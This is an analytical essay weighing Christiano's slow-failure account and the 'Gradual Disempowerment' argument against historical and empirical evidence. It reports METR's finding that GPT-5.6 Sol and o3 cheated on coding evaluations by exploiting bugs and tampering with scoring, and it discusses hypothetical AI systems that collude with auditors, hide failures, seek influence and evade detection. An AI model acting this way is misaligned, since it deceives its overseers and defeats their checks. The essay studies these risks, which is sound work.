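A similar scandal in a force that used AI would be weak evidence for Christiano's account, since Washington's faults, such as missing access controls, were ordinary. But the case gives a baseline for comparison: the errors lasted about a decade, outsiders forced an investigation, and the auditors could explain in plain language what had gone wrong.

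In the third step, people repair the proxy. The town could judge its police by the survey of residents instead of by reports. The AI system might then learn to improve the survey answers with a week of reassuring messages, and the town would have to ban those as well. Christiano expects repairs like this to work for a while, and his critics also expect repairs to succeed, so a successful repair wouldn't show which view is right. To test them, someone would have to record how long each distortion went unnoticed and how much work it took to fix. If Christiano is right, both should rise as AI takes over more of the work. A fall in both because auditors had good AI tools of their own would support the critics.

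The third step also has a human precedent. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) discusses CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity. The figures affect officers' promotion and pay. Clarke writes that CompStat made cities much safer at first, but that officers later under-recorded crimes to keep the rate down. In one year New York reported that crime had fallen by 80%, while officers said in interviews that the fall was closer to 40%. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, and they look too large to describe a single year. If the police had recorded every crime beforehand, they would now be leaving out two thirds of the crimes that still occurred. Still, people eventually caught the manipulation.

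Clarke thinks they caught it partly because outsiders can understand a human institution, and he worries that AI systems will be harder to inspect. Shah disagreed in the comments, arguing that researchers can examine the inside of an AI system much more easily than a brain, so replacing police officers with AI systems one at a time shouldn't make the force harder to understand. Another commenter replied that it is easier to learn why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's software showed someone a post, because the editor can answer questions.

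### When repairs become too hard

Most of the argument depends on the fourth step, but Christiano gives it only two sentences in the 2019 post. He writes that as the system grows more complex, repairing it will itself require trial and error, aimed at some other measurable target. Eventually, he says, millions of systems pursuing simple goals will work against any large attempt to fix the problem.

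Two years later he described this step in much more detail in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. It begins with failures that people understand. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors and reports a great quarter without the revenue to match. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupted communications make everything look fine. People fix these failures by penalising frauds that come to light later, adding cameras and auditing the auditors. But AI systems design and maintain the new safeguards, and each one adds to what people would have to understand. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives a reason to expect this. People now often have to understand a field quite well before they can use AI in it, but that work is likely to be automated too.

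The later story also contains a sign people could look for. When people investigate a suspected problem, some AI auditors tell them that nothing is wrong. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand. A police force could test for this now by planting a hundred misclassified crimes in its records and asking its AI auditors to find them. If the auditors flagged mainly the planted errors, and staff could confirm each one from the file, people could still repair the system. If the auditors raised as many alarms about clean records as about altered ones, Christiano's fourth step would have begun in that force.

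Christiano makes another testable claim when he writes that states that slow down will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. A country that restricted AI in its police and courts for ten years without falling behind would be a counterexample, although a weak one if it were small and imported everything else from faster neighbours.

A defender could still reconcile the story with many different outcomes. Christiano doesn't say how long repairs would keep working, and he thinks it is also likely that people never get fraud by AI systems under control. He does guess that between 3 and 30 years would pass from when the world starts to look odd to when AI transforms it completely. He finds the story much less frightening if progress is a lot slower, because people would have time to solve the problems.

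Part II of the 2019 post concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training tries out a vast number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would also score well, because doing its job is a good way to get more responsibility, and a test for good behaviour would teach it to look good. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. They would be useful and inoffensive until society could no longer recover from many of them failing together. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster might then start a chain of failures. He expects some small failures beforehand, but says that if people handle these well, there may be no medium-sized ones to warn them. Part II is harder to test than Part I because a quiet decade could mean either that the danger was never there or that people had only removed its visible signs.

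### Dantzig's diet and two other objections

In December 2019 a LessWrong user published three objections to Part I. The first drew on the experience of George Dantzig, the American mathematician who invented the simplex algorithm in the late 1940s. The algorithm finds the best solution to problems in which a quantity, such as cost, depends linearly on many others. Dantzig collected data on foods and told his wife to feed him whatever diet the computer produced. The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

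The critic argued that people try a new tool on everything, quickly notice where it fails and stop using it there. Around 1950, someone could have worried that computers would make people forget love and justice because nobody can calculate them. As far as the critic could see, this hadn't happened.

One commenter replied that Dantzig's computer only gave advice, which he could ignore, whereas modern systems act with some independence and make subtler mistakes. This is a good answer, and it points to a possible source of trouble, which is mistakes that people can't recognize. Dantzig didn't need a theory of nutrition to know that nobody can drink 500 gallons of vinegar, but a city council reading an AI system's plan for policing may have no equivalent knowledge.

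Another commenter thought that Part I applied only once AI was responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, so there was hardly any precedent to consult. That reply protects the account from any counterevidence that appears before the 90% mark, but it also rules out any supporting evidence until then, when a warning would be of little use.

The critic's second objection was that companies had already deployed a lot of machine learning by the end of the 2010s, so the problem should have been showing up gradually, but there was no evidence of it. Commenters offered bias in automated decisions as one example, since nobody can measure fairness directly. Another was the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that social media software learns to make users more extreme because extreme people click more predictably.

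Neither example is convincing. Shah doubted that biased policing software was a case of a bad proxy winning, because people who compared it with the biased human decisions it replaced might still prefer the software. Russell's claim fits poorly with the Facebook experiments during the 2020 election, in which changing the feed did not alter political attitudes, although those experiments lasted only a few months. Christiano himself doesn't rely on Russell's claim. He later wrote that Facebook's feed steered the world towards polarisation about as much as a toaster steers it towards toast, meaning that polarisation was a side effect and the software was not choosing actions for their long-term results.

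The third objection was that Christiano had picked one of machine learning's many weaknesses. Machine learning was also bad at tasks with little data and at working out causes, and one could write a pessimistic story about those too. A commenter answered that he expected deep learning to overcome the other weaknesses, and that its trouble doing what people mean, rather than what they measure, was the most likely to remain. He was at least partly right about data, because later models learned from huge amounts of ordinary text and then needed only a few examples of a new task. But the same models also became much better at following loosely worded instructions, which Christiano's account gave less reason to expect.

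### Clarke's five ways of getting stuck

Clarke thought that Part I was "quite thin on some important details", and spent about 70 hours trying to fill them in during a summer research fellowship. He wanted to know why people wouldn't simply change course once they saw the harm, and he suggested five reasons:

1. Each company or agency does better in the short term by using AI, even if everyone would be better off using less of it.
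2. People who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions.
3. The statistics look good, so it isn't clear that anything is wrong.
4. Society comes to depend on the systems, and people stop learning the skills to replace them.
5. The systems themselves work against attempts to change them.

This makes the account easier to test. To test the fourth reason, a hospital or police force could switch off its AI systems for a day each year and see how much work the staff could still do. Clarke also wants a respectable body of writing that roughly predicts the early warning signs, so that people would respond when they saw them. This is more or less what people who object to vague forecasts are asking for.

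He supports the list with precedents. Climate change illustrates the first three reasons. Farming illustrates the first and the fourth. Farmers outnumbered hunter-gatherers and displaced them, and their descendants could no longer live by hunting, even though farming may have made people less healthy.

The colonisation of New Zealand is his closest parallel. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Each tribe had good reason to trade land for British guns, since tribes without guns fared terribly in intertribal wars. The trade made the Māori better off at first, and around 540 chiefs signed the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi. Once the settlers were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars, and by 1872 they had much of the control over the country's future.

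Shah found the New Zealand case surprisingly apt and thought that dependence and opposition explained most of the outcome. But the settlers knew what they wanted and could adjust their plans when the Māori resisted, so the case is a better precedent for Part II, or for the later stages of Part I, than for a decline that nobody intends.

Clarke left it to others to look for cases where people did change course, and there is at least one good one. Chemical companies profited from the gases that damaged the ozone layer, some of them lobbied against restrictions, and the science was uncertain for years. Governments nevertheless agreed to limit the gases in 1987 and later phased most of them out. The first three reasons on Clarke's list were all present, but they didn't prevent a change of course. The case doesn't test the last two, because substitutes were available and gases can't resist being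 phased out.

He also found that readers disagreed about how bad the outcome would be. His own list ranges from slow extinction to a world much better than today's in which people can't use most of what the universe offers. One commenter on the 2019 critique pictured everyone leading a great life without much say over the future, and reported that none of the roughly six people he discussed this with shared that picture. People lose influence at both extremes, but their welfare could rise or fall, so researchers would have to measure influence rather than welfare.

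### Ngo's demand for exceptional evidence

In January 2021 Ngo called Christiano's claims highly exceptional and said they needed exceptional evidence, but he could find only half a blog post and Clarke's follow-up. He argued that new technologies usually do more good than harm and that people usually restrict the uses that turn out badly. He expected people to try even harder to stop an unprecedented catastrophe.

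Ngo also disputed the steps in Christiano's account. He argued that to hide its failures for years, a police AI would have to stop surveys and journalists from exposing them. Training on quick feedback wouldn't teach it to do that. It would need to reason about society roughly as well as people do, and a system that capable could also follow a vague instruction such as "make the town safer". Ngo also doubted that anyone would force police departments to hand over so much power, because voters hardly look at the laws their politicians pass, and the largest companies have plenty of cash and don't need every possible gain. He didn't think the United States seemed very worried about falling behind China. Christiano disagreed, and American restrictions on chip exports from 2022 onwards suggest that he was right.

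Ngo then made a historical comparison that goes to the centre of the reply from history. If somebody had written a similar post a few centuries ago, warning that human physical power would lose out to machines, he would have made the same complaint. The imaginary author would have been right that muscles would lose. Engines now do almost all the heavy work in rich countries. But people still decide what the engines are for, so anyone who had inferred a loss of control from the direction alone would have been badly wrong. (Whether the workers gained is another matter, as the handloom weavers found out.)

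Christiano replied by naming a difference between the two cases, rather than by saying that nobody in 1780 could have known how it would turn out. He saw no way people could use physical power for some long-term goals but not for others. A steam engine can pump water out of a landowner's mine or into a public reservoir. But he argued that automated reasoning may be easier to apply to some long-term goals than to others, namely those that resemble the targets used in training or that training happens to produce most easily. If so, the future will drift towards those goals even while everyone benefits from the technology.

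That answer meets the standard of the weak version because it depends on a claim about how AI systems learn, which people can test without waiting to see the outcome. The comparison isn't perfect, because machine power also suited some purposes better than others. It made cloth far cheaper but did little for the care of small children. But people who cared more about children than cloth could still notice this and act on it, an ability Christiano thinks they could lose.

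### What a system learns from its ratings

The exchange then turned to generalization, which is how a system behaves in situations its training didn't cover. Suppose a company trains a system on week-long tasks, with people rating the results, and then uses it for tasks that take years. The system may have learned to follow instructions or to do whatever a rater would score highly. The two lead to the same behaviour except where the rater can be fooled.

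Ngo thought that following instructions was the more natural lesson for a system to learn, because early in training it isn't good at fooling anyone, and it sees and responds to instructions directly. He also distinguished the quick feedback developers use in training from the slower checks people use to decide whether to keep a system running. Whole academic disciplines might study the effects of the most powerful systems for years. A system would never have trained on those studies, so it would have had no practice in deceiving the researchers.

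Christiano expected developers to close that gap by training systems to pass the expensive checks too, because they want systems that do. He thought it was realistic to collect 10,000 past examples of year-long plans. But a system could pass every check that people know how to run and still not give them what they want. If developers really tried, he thought the chance of a helpful generalization was at least 25% or 50%, and at most 50% or 75%.

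Christiano conceded that generalization was "critical to what happens and not really explored in the post", which he had meant mostly as an illustration of what failure might look like. He also said his views on the details had changed considerably in two years. Ngo became much more sympathetic to the argument, though he still thought it relied heavily on an idea of natural generalization that nobody had examined properly.

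The concession shows that Christiano's 2019 account was too vague about why systems would learn to please their raters. He didn't need to predict details such as which city's police would go wrong first, but readers need that explanation to tell which experiment would prove him wrong. After the exchange with Ngo, it's possible to describe one. Researchers could train a system with raters who make a known mistake, then see whether it follows the instructions or exploits the mistake in new tasks where nobody is rating it.

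### How much a missing detail should matter

Christiano's remark that any precise vision of catastrophe is unlikely holds even if the details depend on one another. Take a story with five of them: a police force makes reported crime its target, the gap first appears in burglary, a survey exposes it, a second system learns to influence the survey, and the city gives up trying to correct the figures. The chance that all five are true is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on:

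P(all five) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(A₅ | A₁, …, A₄)

With an illustrative 50% at each stage, given the earlier ones, this again comes to about 3%.

The wider class of outcomes may be far more likely. If there were eight such stories, each with a 3% chance and no two of them compatible, the chance that one of them came true would be 24%. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He puts the loss from a complete failure close to 100%, so if we ignore partial failures, his guess implies a roughly 10% to 20% chance of complete failure. The guess covers every kind of failure, not only the slow kind.

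However, the probabilities of the mechanism's steps multiply in the same way as those of the details. If each of the four steps in the police example had a 70% chance, given the earlier ones, the chance of all four would be 24%. A forecaster can leave out the burglaries and the survey and lose nothing, but her forecast still depends on the step in which repairs become too hard, and that step lowers the forecast's probability even if she doesn't mention it.

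How much an observation should change the forecast depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if the account is true than if it is false. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a reader gives Christiano's account a 10% chance and then learns that a police department has manipulated its crime figures. Officials did this long before AI, so she may think the news is equally likely whether or not the account is true. If so, she should stay at 10%.

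Suppose a sign has a 60% chance of appearing if the account is true and a 15% chance if it is false. The sign might be that distortions take longer and longer to discover in the forces that use the most AI. In 1,000 cases like this one, the account would be true in 100, and 60 of those would show the sign. It would be false in 900, and 135 of those would show it. So if the sign appears, the probability rises to 60 out of 195, or about 31%. If researchers look properly and don't find it, the probability falls to 40 out of 805, or about 5%.

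The 31% and the 5% average to the original 10% when weighted by how often each result occurs. So a defender who wants a discovery to raise confidence in the account has to let a failed search lower it. A vague forecast may not give any observation different probabilities depending on whether the forecast is true, such as the 60% and 15% used here. Its probability then stays at 10% whatever happens. The vagueness objection is that no observation can count for or against such a forecast, which doesn't show that the forecast is false.

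### Models that exploit their scoring

The best recent evidence on Christiano's account comes from tests of AI models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

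METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In some cases the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another task the model extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's ability depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

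| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledges in its documentation that the model sometimes cheats on tasks. In June 2025, METR had already described OpenAI's o3 model tampering with the code that timed or scored its work.

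This is good evidence for the second step, in which the proxy and the goal separate. The score was a proxy for solving the task, and a capable system found ways to raise the score without solving the task. It's also some evidence against Ngo's hope that systems would mostly learn to follow instructions, since the model used some methods that the tasks ruled out. METR warns that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may reflect the test as much as the model.

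The result for the third step is mixed. METR's staff caught the exploits, understood them and marked them as failures, as people do in the early part of Christiano's story. But in correcting for the exploits they lost their measurement, and they had to judge the model's capabilities from other benchmarks and the general trend.

METR found the overt cheating partly reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring catches this much, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a model seeking power. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because they could have learned to avoid detection. These two reactions are consistent as long as visible cheating really does lower the concern about hidden plots. Somebody who took visible cheating as support for Part I and its disappearance as support for Part II would have a theory that neither result could count against,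 like a Marxist with two readings of impoverishment.

The fourth step remains untested. METR's tasks have correct answers, the testers can read the logs, and no police chief or shareholder loses anything when the testers reject a result. An institution that had lost the ability to correct its systems would have none of these advantages. Christiano and his critics both expect models to find loopholes, as simple programs were already doing in the 1990s. Suppose that widespread cheating on tests had a 95% chance of appearing if his whole account is true and an 80% chance if it is false. Seeing it would raise a reader's confidence in the account from 10% to about 12%. To raise it much further, researchers would have to study the police forces, hospitals and companies that use such systems, and find out whether the systems' mistakes are getting harder for people to find and correct.

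## The gradual disempowerment argument

In Christiano's account, people lose control because AI systems pursue the wrong targets. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote, argues that people could lose control even if AI systems are obedient. It argues that governments and employers have served ordinary people fairly well partly because they needed them, and that they will lose this reason if machines can work, fight and invent more cheaply.

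People influence large systems explicitly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also do so without trying, because employers have to offer wages that somebody will accept and governments need most of their officials, soldiers and taxpayers to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

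Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. They do so partly because people vote, buy and protest, and partly because they run on human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively, as in Christiano's police example.
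5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows richer, for instance, can buy more political influence.
6. If all three systems drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, but their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period between the two. He told his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that the frightening phase would begin once the machine economy had doubled enough times for some basic resource to run short.

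The paper's least familiar argument is about culture. Ideas that ruin the people who hold them have tended to die out, because communities that adopt them fail. An ideology that AI systems could spread and sustain by themselves would not face that limit. The authors' early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In 2023 users posted their conversations with it online. The posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The authors admit the harm was small.

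Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another can turn an economic problem into a political one. For instance, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that was no longer funded by their taxes.

### An argument from the lack of precedent

Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier technologies are a poor guide because they all left people indispensable. This is almost the opposite of the reply from history, which they do not use. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. Even the cruellest governments of the past needed people to staff their police forces, and Kulveit and colleagues think this limited how badly such governments could treat everyone.

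Near its end, "Gradual Disempowerment" comes close to the strong version when it warns of "types of harm we cannot easily conceptualize or even recognize in advance". On its own, that warning would excuse almost any gap in the account. But the paper has already given a mechanism by then, and it lists similar dynamics in past technological transitions as a subject for further research.

If AI is as new as "Gradual Disempowerment" claims, two centuries of rising living standards don't refute its argument, but no past case can fully confirm it either. History can offer only partial precedents, in which something other than AI made a government more or less dependent on its people. The paper cites historian Charles Tilly's argument that rulers who needed taxes and soldiers had to concede rights in return. It also cites mass schooling, which is a less convincing example. One study it cites, by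 political scientist Agustina Paglayan, finds that governments often expanded primary schools after civil wars to teach obedience. Those governments depended on their people, but they responded by trying to change what people wanted.

The most useful precedent is the rentier state, which gets much of its income from a source such as oil rather than from its citizens' work. There are dozens of these states and decades of data about them.

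### Oil money and the need for taxpayers

In the paper's account, the government raises less money from human work, so it needs less consent from people and therefore responds less to what they want.

Suppose a government collects £100 billion a year, of which £80 billion comes from taxes on work. It is considering a ban on an opposition movement, and expects the ban to cause strikes that would reduce taxable work by 10% for a year. The strikes would cost it £8 billion. If AI companies paid £90 billion and workers only £10 billion, the same strikes would cost it £1 billion. A government that thought the ban was worth £3 billion would go ahead only in the second case.

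This assumes that lost revenue is the main thing holding the government back. The government may also fear that it will lose an election or that its police will refuse to enforce the ban. Kulveit and colleagues therefore add that AI could replace police officers and soldiers, who can disobey orders, and could help a government stop protests before they grow.

In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found evidence for the link. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he tested whether a country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its score on a scale of democracy five years later. After he adjusted for income, religion and the country's earlier score, oil exporters were less democratic, and this held outside the Middle East too. Exporters of other minerals showed a similar pattern, but exporters of crops did not. This fits the theory,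 because farming employs many people and a government can't easily collect the proceeds without them.

Ross found some support for the idea that oil lets rulers keep taxes low and buy off opponents. He also found some support for the ideas that oil money pays for repression, and that it makes a country rich without the education and new kinds of work that might otherwise have led people to demand a say in government. Only the tax explanation closely matches the paper's claim about revenue.

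Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged such findings in "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011), arguing that oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. For example, one country might score 2 out of 10 for democracy both before and after it finds oil, while another scores 8 throughout and never finds any. Comparing the two would show a 6-point gap, but following each country over time would show that oil had no effect on the score.

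Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, using data from as early as 1800 to 2006. They asked whether a country became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals, and whether it fell behind neighbours that had none. They found no such pattern, and many of their estimates suggested the opposite.

Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the same data show a harmful effect after the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the oil money until that decade, when many governments took control of the industry as prices soared. The theory implies this split in the data, since oil can free a government from its taxpayers only if the government gets the money. Without such a reason, splitting the data after an unwelcome result can be an evasion, like some defences of Marx. Anyone can check the split against the year each country nationalised its oil.

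Another study from 2014 is more relevant to rich democracies. David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Roberts Clark examined 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and found that reliance on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic, but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. The usual example is Norway, which struck oil in 1969 and stayed democratic. Overall, the evidence suggests that easy revenue helps autocrats stay in power, but gives much less reason to think that it turns democracies into autocracies.

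This weakens Kulveit and colleagues' argument but doesn't refute it. Norway's government still needs nurses, soldiers and engineers, and most Norwegian adults work and pay tax. Oil replaces some tax revenue, whereas AI might replace tax revenue, officials and soldiers all at once. A government that depended on AI companies would also be less free than one that owned an oil field, because companies can lobby and move abroad, and it might end up responding to them rather than to its citizens.

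*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens (small chunks of text) that AI models process, applies the comparison with oil states to AI without testing it. It claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman, high-income countries whose governments give citizens many jobs and subsidies but little political say. A token tax would also make the government depend more on AI revenue, the condition the argument warns about. *Position* proposes passing the law before governments lose their reasons to help citizens, but a later government could keep the tax and stop sharing the money.

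### Who would lose power

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, set out the main objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* in August 2025. He accepts that people would lose their wages, but says some would still own shares, land and companies. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition among them may push those wages down to the cost of the computing they run on. If it doesn't, governments can tax the wages at more than 50% and hand out the proceeds.

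He also suggests a way to avoid depending on the government's goodwill every year. The state could give everyone a sum from AI taxes, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. At a 5% return, for example, a $400,000 grant would provide $20,000 a year.

Kulveit replied under the post that it is hard to own the right assets during a radical change in technology, and that owners depend on the state to enforce their rights. Davidson answered that owners already depend on the state. Probably the best reply came from a commenter writing on Kulveit's behalf, who said that someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage. A pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing else to live on, and in an economy without human work everybody would be in the pensioner's position.

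Alaska has tried something similar on a small scale. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money, and it has no state income tax. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut, so residents' income from the fund was less secure than it had looked. But Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and the winner had promised larger dividends. Even though the state government hardly taxed residents' incomes, it still had to answer to them because they could vote.

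Davidson's larger objection is to the idea that everyone would lose power. He agrees that governments may stop caring about citizens whose work they don't need, but he expects power to end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials, and can't see how they would be disempowered too. There are few enough of them to make a deal with each other, and if the AI systems are trustworthy, their AI advisers would warn them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite trustworthy AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals.

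Kulveit disputes the idea that a few dozen people would be in charge. A great deal happens in Britain in the name of the king, who decides very little of it. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution rather than its head, who would increasingly sign what the systems propose. A co-author added that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power in exchange for leaving their AI unconstrained afterward.

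The comparison with kings is weaker than it sounds. Another commenter pointed out that the English took power from their kings openly, executing Charles I and deposing James II. On that reading, the precedent is open conflict, followed by quiet surrender elsewhere. The commenter thought persuasion also played a part, since aristocrats read Voltaire because he was wittier than the writers on their own side.

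If Davidson is right, presidents and chief executives should gain control as everyone else loses it, whereas if Kulveit is right, these leaders should find it increasingly hard to overrule the systems that advise them. To test which is right, researchers could record how often a minister rejects an AI recommendation and whether the department then does what the minister wanted.

Davidson also made the best case he could for the other side. In this scenario, roughly twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers who prefer flattery to warnings. Companies stop selling AI systems that tell people unwelcome truths about the future, and people adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He would also rather deal with the problems as they emerge, since a slow process gives people time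 to understand it and respond, but that is reasonable only if somebody can tell that the process has started.

### One mechanism or any slow decline

People have to agree on what "gradual disempowerment" means before they can measure it. A short LessWrong post, *Consider Tabooing Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that many people use the term for any scenario in which humans lose power slowly, while readers take it to mean the specific argument in the paper. People may then think they agree about a danger when they have different ones in mind. A commenter replied that readers will take the words literally regardless of the intended meaning, and that writers can clear up misunderstandings when they arise.

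The confusion already affects research. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Its flowchart shows a different process, in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford to live. Either could happen without a government losing interest in its citizens, and that loss of interest is the step the oil studies help to test.

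*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also discusses the paper alongside the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account, in which accumulated damage ends in a sudden collapse. It criticises both for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. The criticism seems stronger against Kasirzadeh. Chip factories and power grids need a working society, so damage that brings a country close to collapse may also stop its AI industry. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the economy can thrive throughout, so there is no obvious reason for AI progress to stop.

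Evidence for one of these accounts may be no evidence at all for another. A wave of cyberattacks on hospitals, for example, would support Kasirzadeh's account but give us very little evidence about whether governments that tax AI companies stop listening to voters.

### Attempts to measure it

Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, is the co-author helping to build the Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud explained that building it is difficult because, to say that a group has lost influence, a researcher must define what the group wants and then work out what would have happened if it had wanted something else. According to the paper, there is also no outside standard for measuring how well a whole economy or state serves people.

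The paper does propose some indicators:

- For the economy, AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems mainly make.
- For culture, the share of popular content that people create, and how common close relationships with AI are.
- For politics, the complexity of laws, the use of AI in writing and enforcing them, and how far democratic procedures still affect results.

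Labour's share of national income is the easiest measure to find, but it can be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues write that it has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, although the series they cite starts in 1950. The official measure for American businesses fell by several percentage points between 2000 and the early 2010s, long before companies could replace workers with chatbots. A further fall would therefore be weak evidence that AI was responsible.

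Wages are even harder to interpret. In a simplified model that the paper illustrates, wages rise for a while as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before it can do them all. So falling wages support the account, but rising wages don't count against it. To make wages a fair test, the account's defenders would have to say roughly how much of the work AI would be doing when wages begin to fall.

The tax base is a better indicator of how much the state depends on its citizens. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of American federal revenue. Some of that is tax on investment income, but the government still depends heavily on people who work. The paper's mechanism requires that dependence to weaken, which has not yet happened in the United States, so the continued importance of American elections is not evidence for or against the mechanism.

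Research on delegated decisions has begun with individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for signs that an exchange might distort the user's beliefs, lead them to judgements that weren't really their own or get them to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters. The potential for such harm grew over the period studied, and users rated conversations with that potential more highly than others.

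The study calls this situational disempowerment and distinguishes it from the permanent, society-wide kind in the 2025 paper. It suggests one connection between them. If teams of people and AI work faster than people alone, but produce work that departs from what people alone would have valued, competition may spread that work through the economy. An employer could test this by giving the same commissions to teams with and without AI, asking the clients which results they would stand by, and seeing which teams won more business. This connection would fail if the teams with AI won more business and clients were as happy with their work as with the other teams' work.

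### Asking a model from 1930

"Gradual Disempowerment" calls for better forecasts as well as better measurements. Duvenaud, a co-author, wants to develop a forecasting method on his models trained only on old text, then apply it to a model trained on text up to the present. Ordinary models won't work for the first step because, as Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu point out, when a model predicts something that happened before its training data ended, nobody can tell whether it is forecasting or remembering.

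In April 2026 Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, presented a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and measured how surprising it found each one:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

P is the probability the model assigns to the exact wording. For a 100-byte description, a rise from 1.2 to 1.5 bits per byte means P is about a billion times smaller.

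The model's surprise increased for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This early result is weak evidence about social forecasting, because even a model that assigned a high probability to space travel would assign a low one to the word "Sputnik". The levelling off also doesn't show that the model predicted the 1990s as well as the 1960s, since all news past a certain date may score as equally surprising.

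Talkie's predictions are poor. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its answers call a second world war unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. This doesn't show that better predictions were impossible in 1930, because the model is small and much of its training text came from error-filled scans. In a controlled test, models trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

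Successes would also be hard to trust, because later text leaks into the training data. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed his New Deal laws. It can also give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter through books catalogued with the wrong date or through an editor's introduction to a reprint. Modern software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts, and Levine and colleagues used present-day Claude models to train talkie in conversation.

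Removing every later sentence would not solve the problem, because people also choose which old texts survive. Sarkar and Vafa (2024) say that a fair test needs training text that was written before the period in question and is free of survivorship bias.

The choice of events has the hindsight problem that Duvenaud described, because newspaper editors fill "On This Day" with what turned out to matter. A better test would pair each outcome with its opposite and include changes that never happened. For the paper's argument, researchers could ask a model trained only on text up to 1930 whether countries that discover oil will become less democratic, more democratic or neither. They would list the countries before seeing any answers. They could then check whether the model predicts better when it has to give a mechanism first.

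### The four questions, link by link

Each link in the argument specifies something different and faces different evidence.

| Link | What it specifies | What could count against it early | What has happened | Whether missing detail matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces most human work | A cause (cheaper, easily copied labour), but no date | AI does most tasks in an industry while the total paid to its workers holds up | No clear answer yet | The date matters to workers and students, less to the theory |
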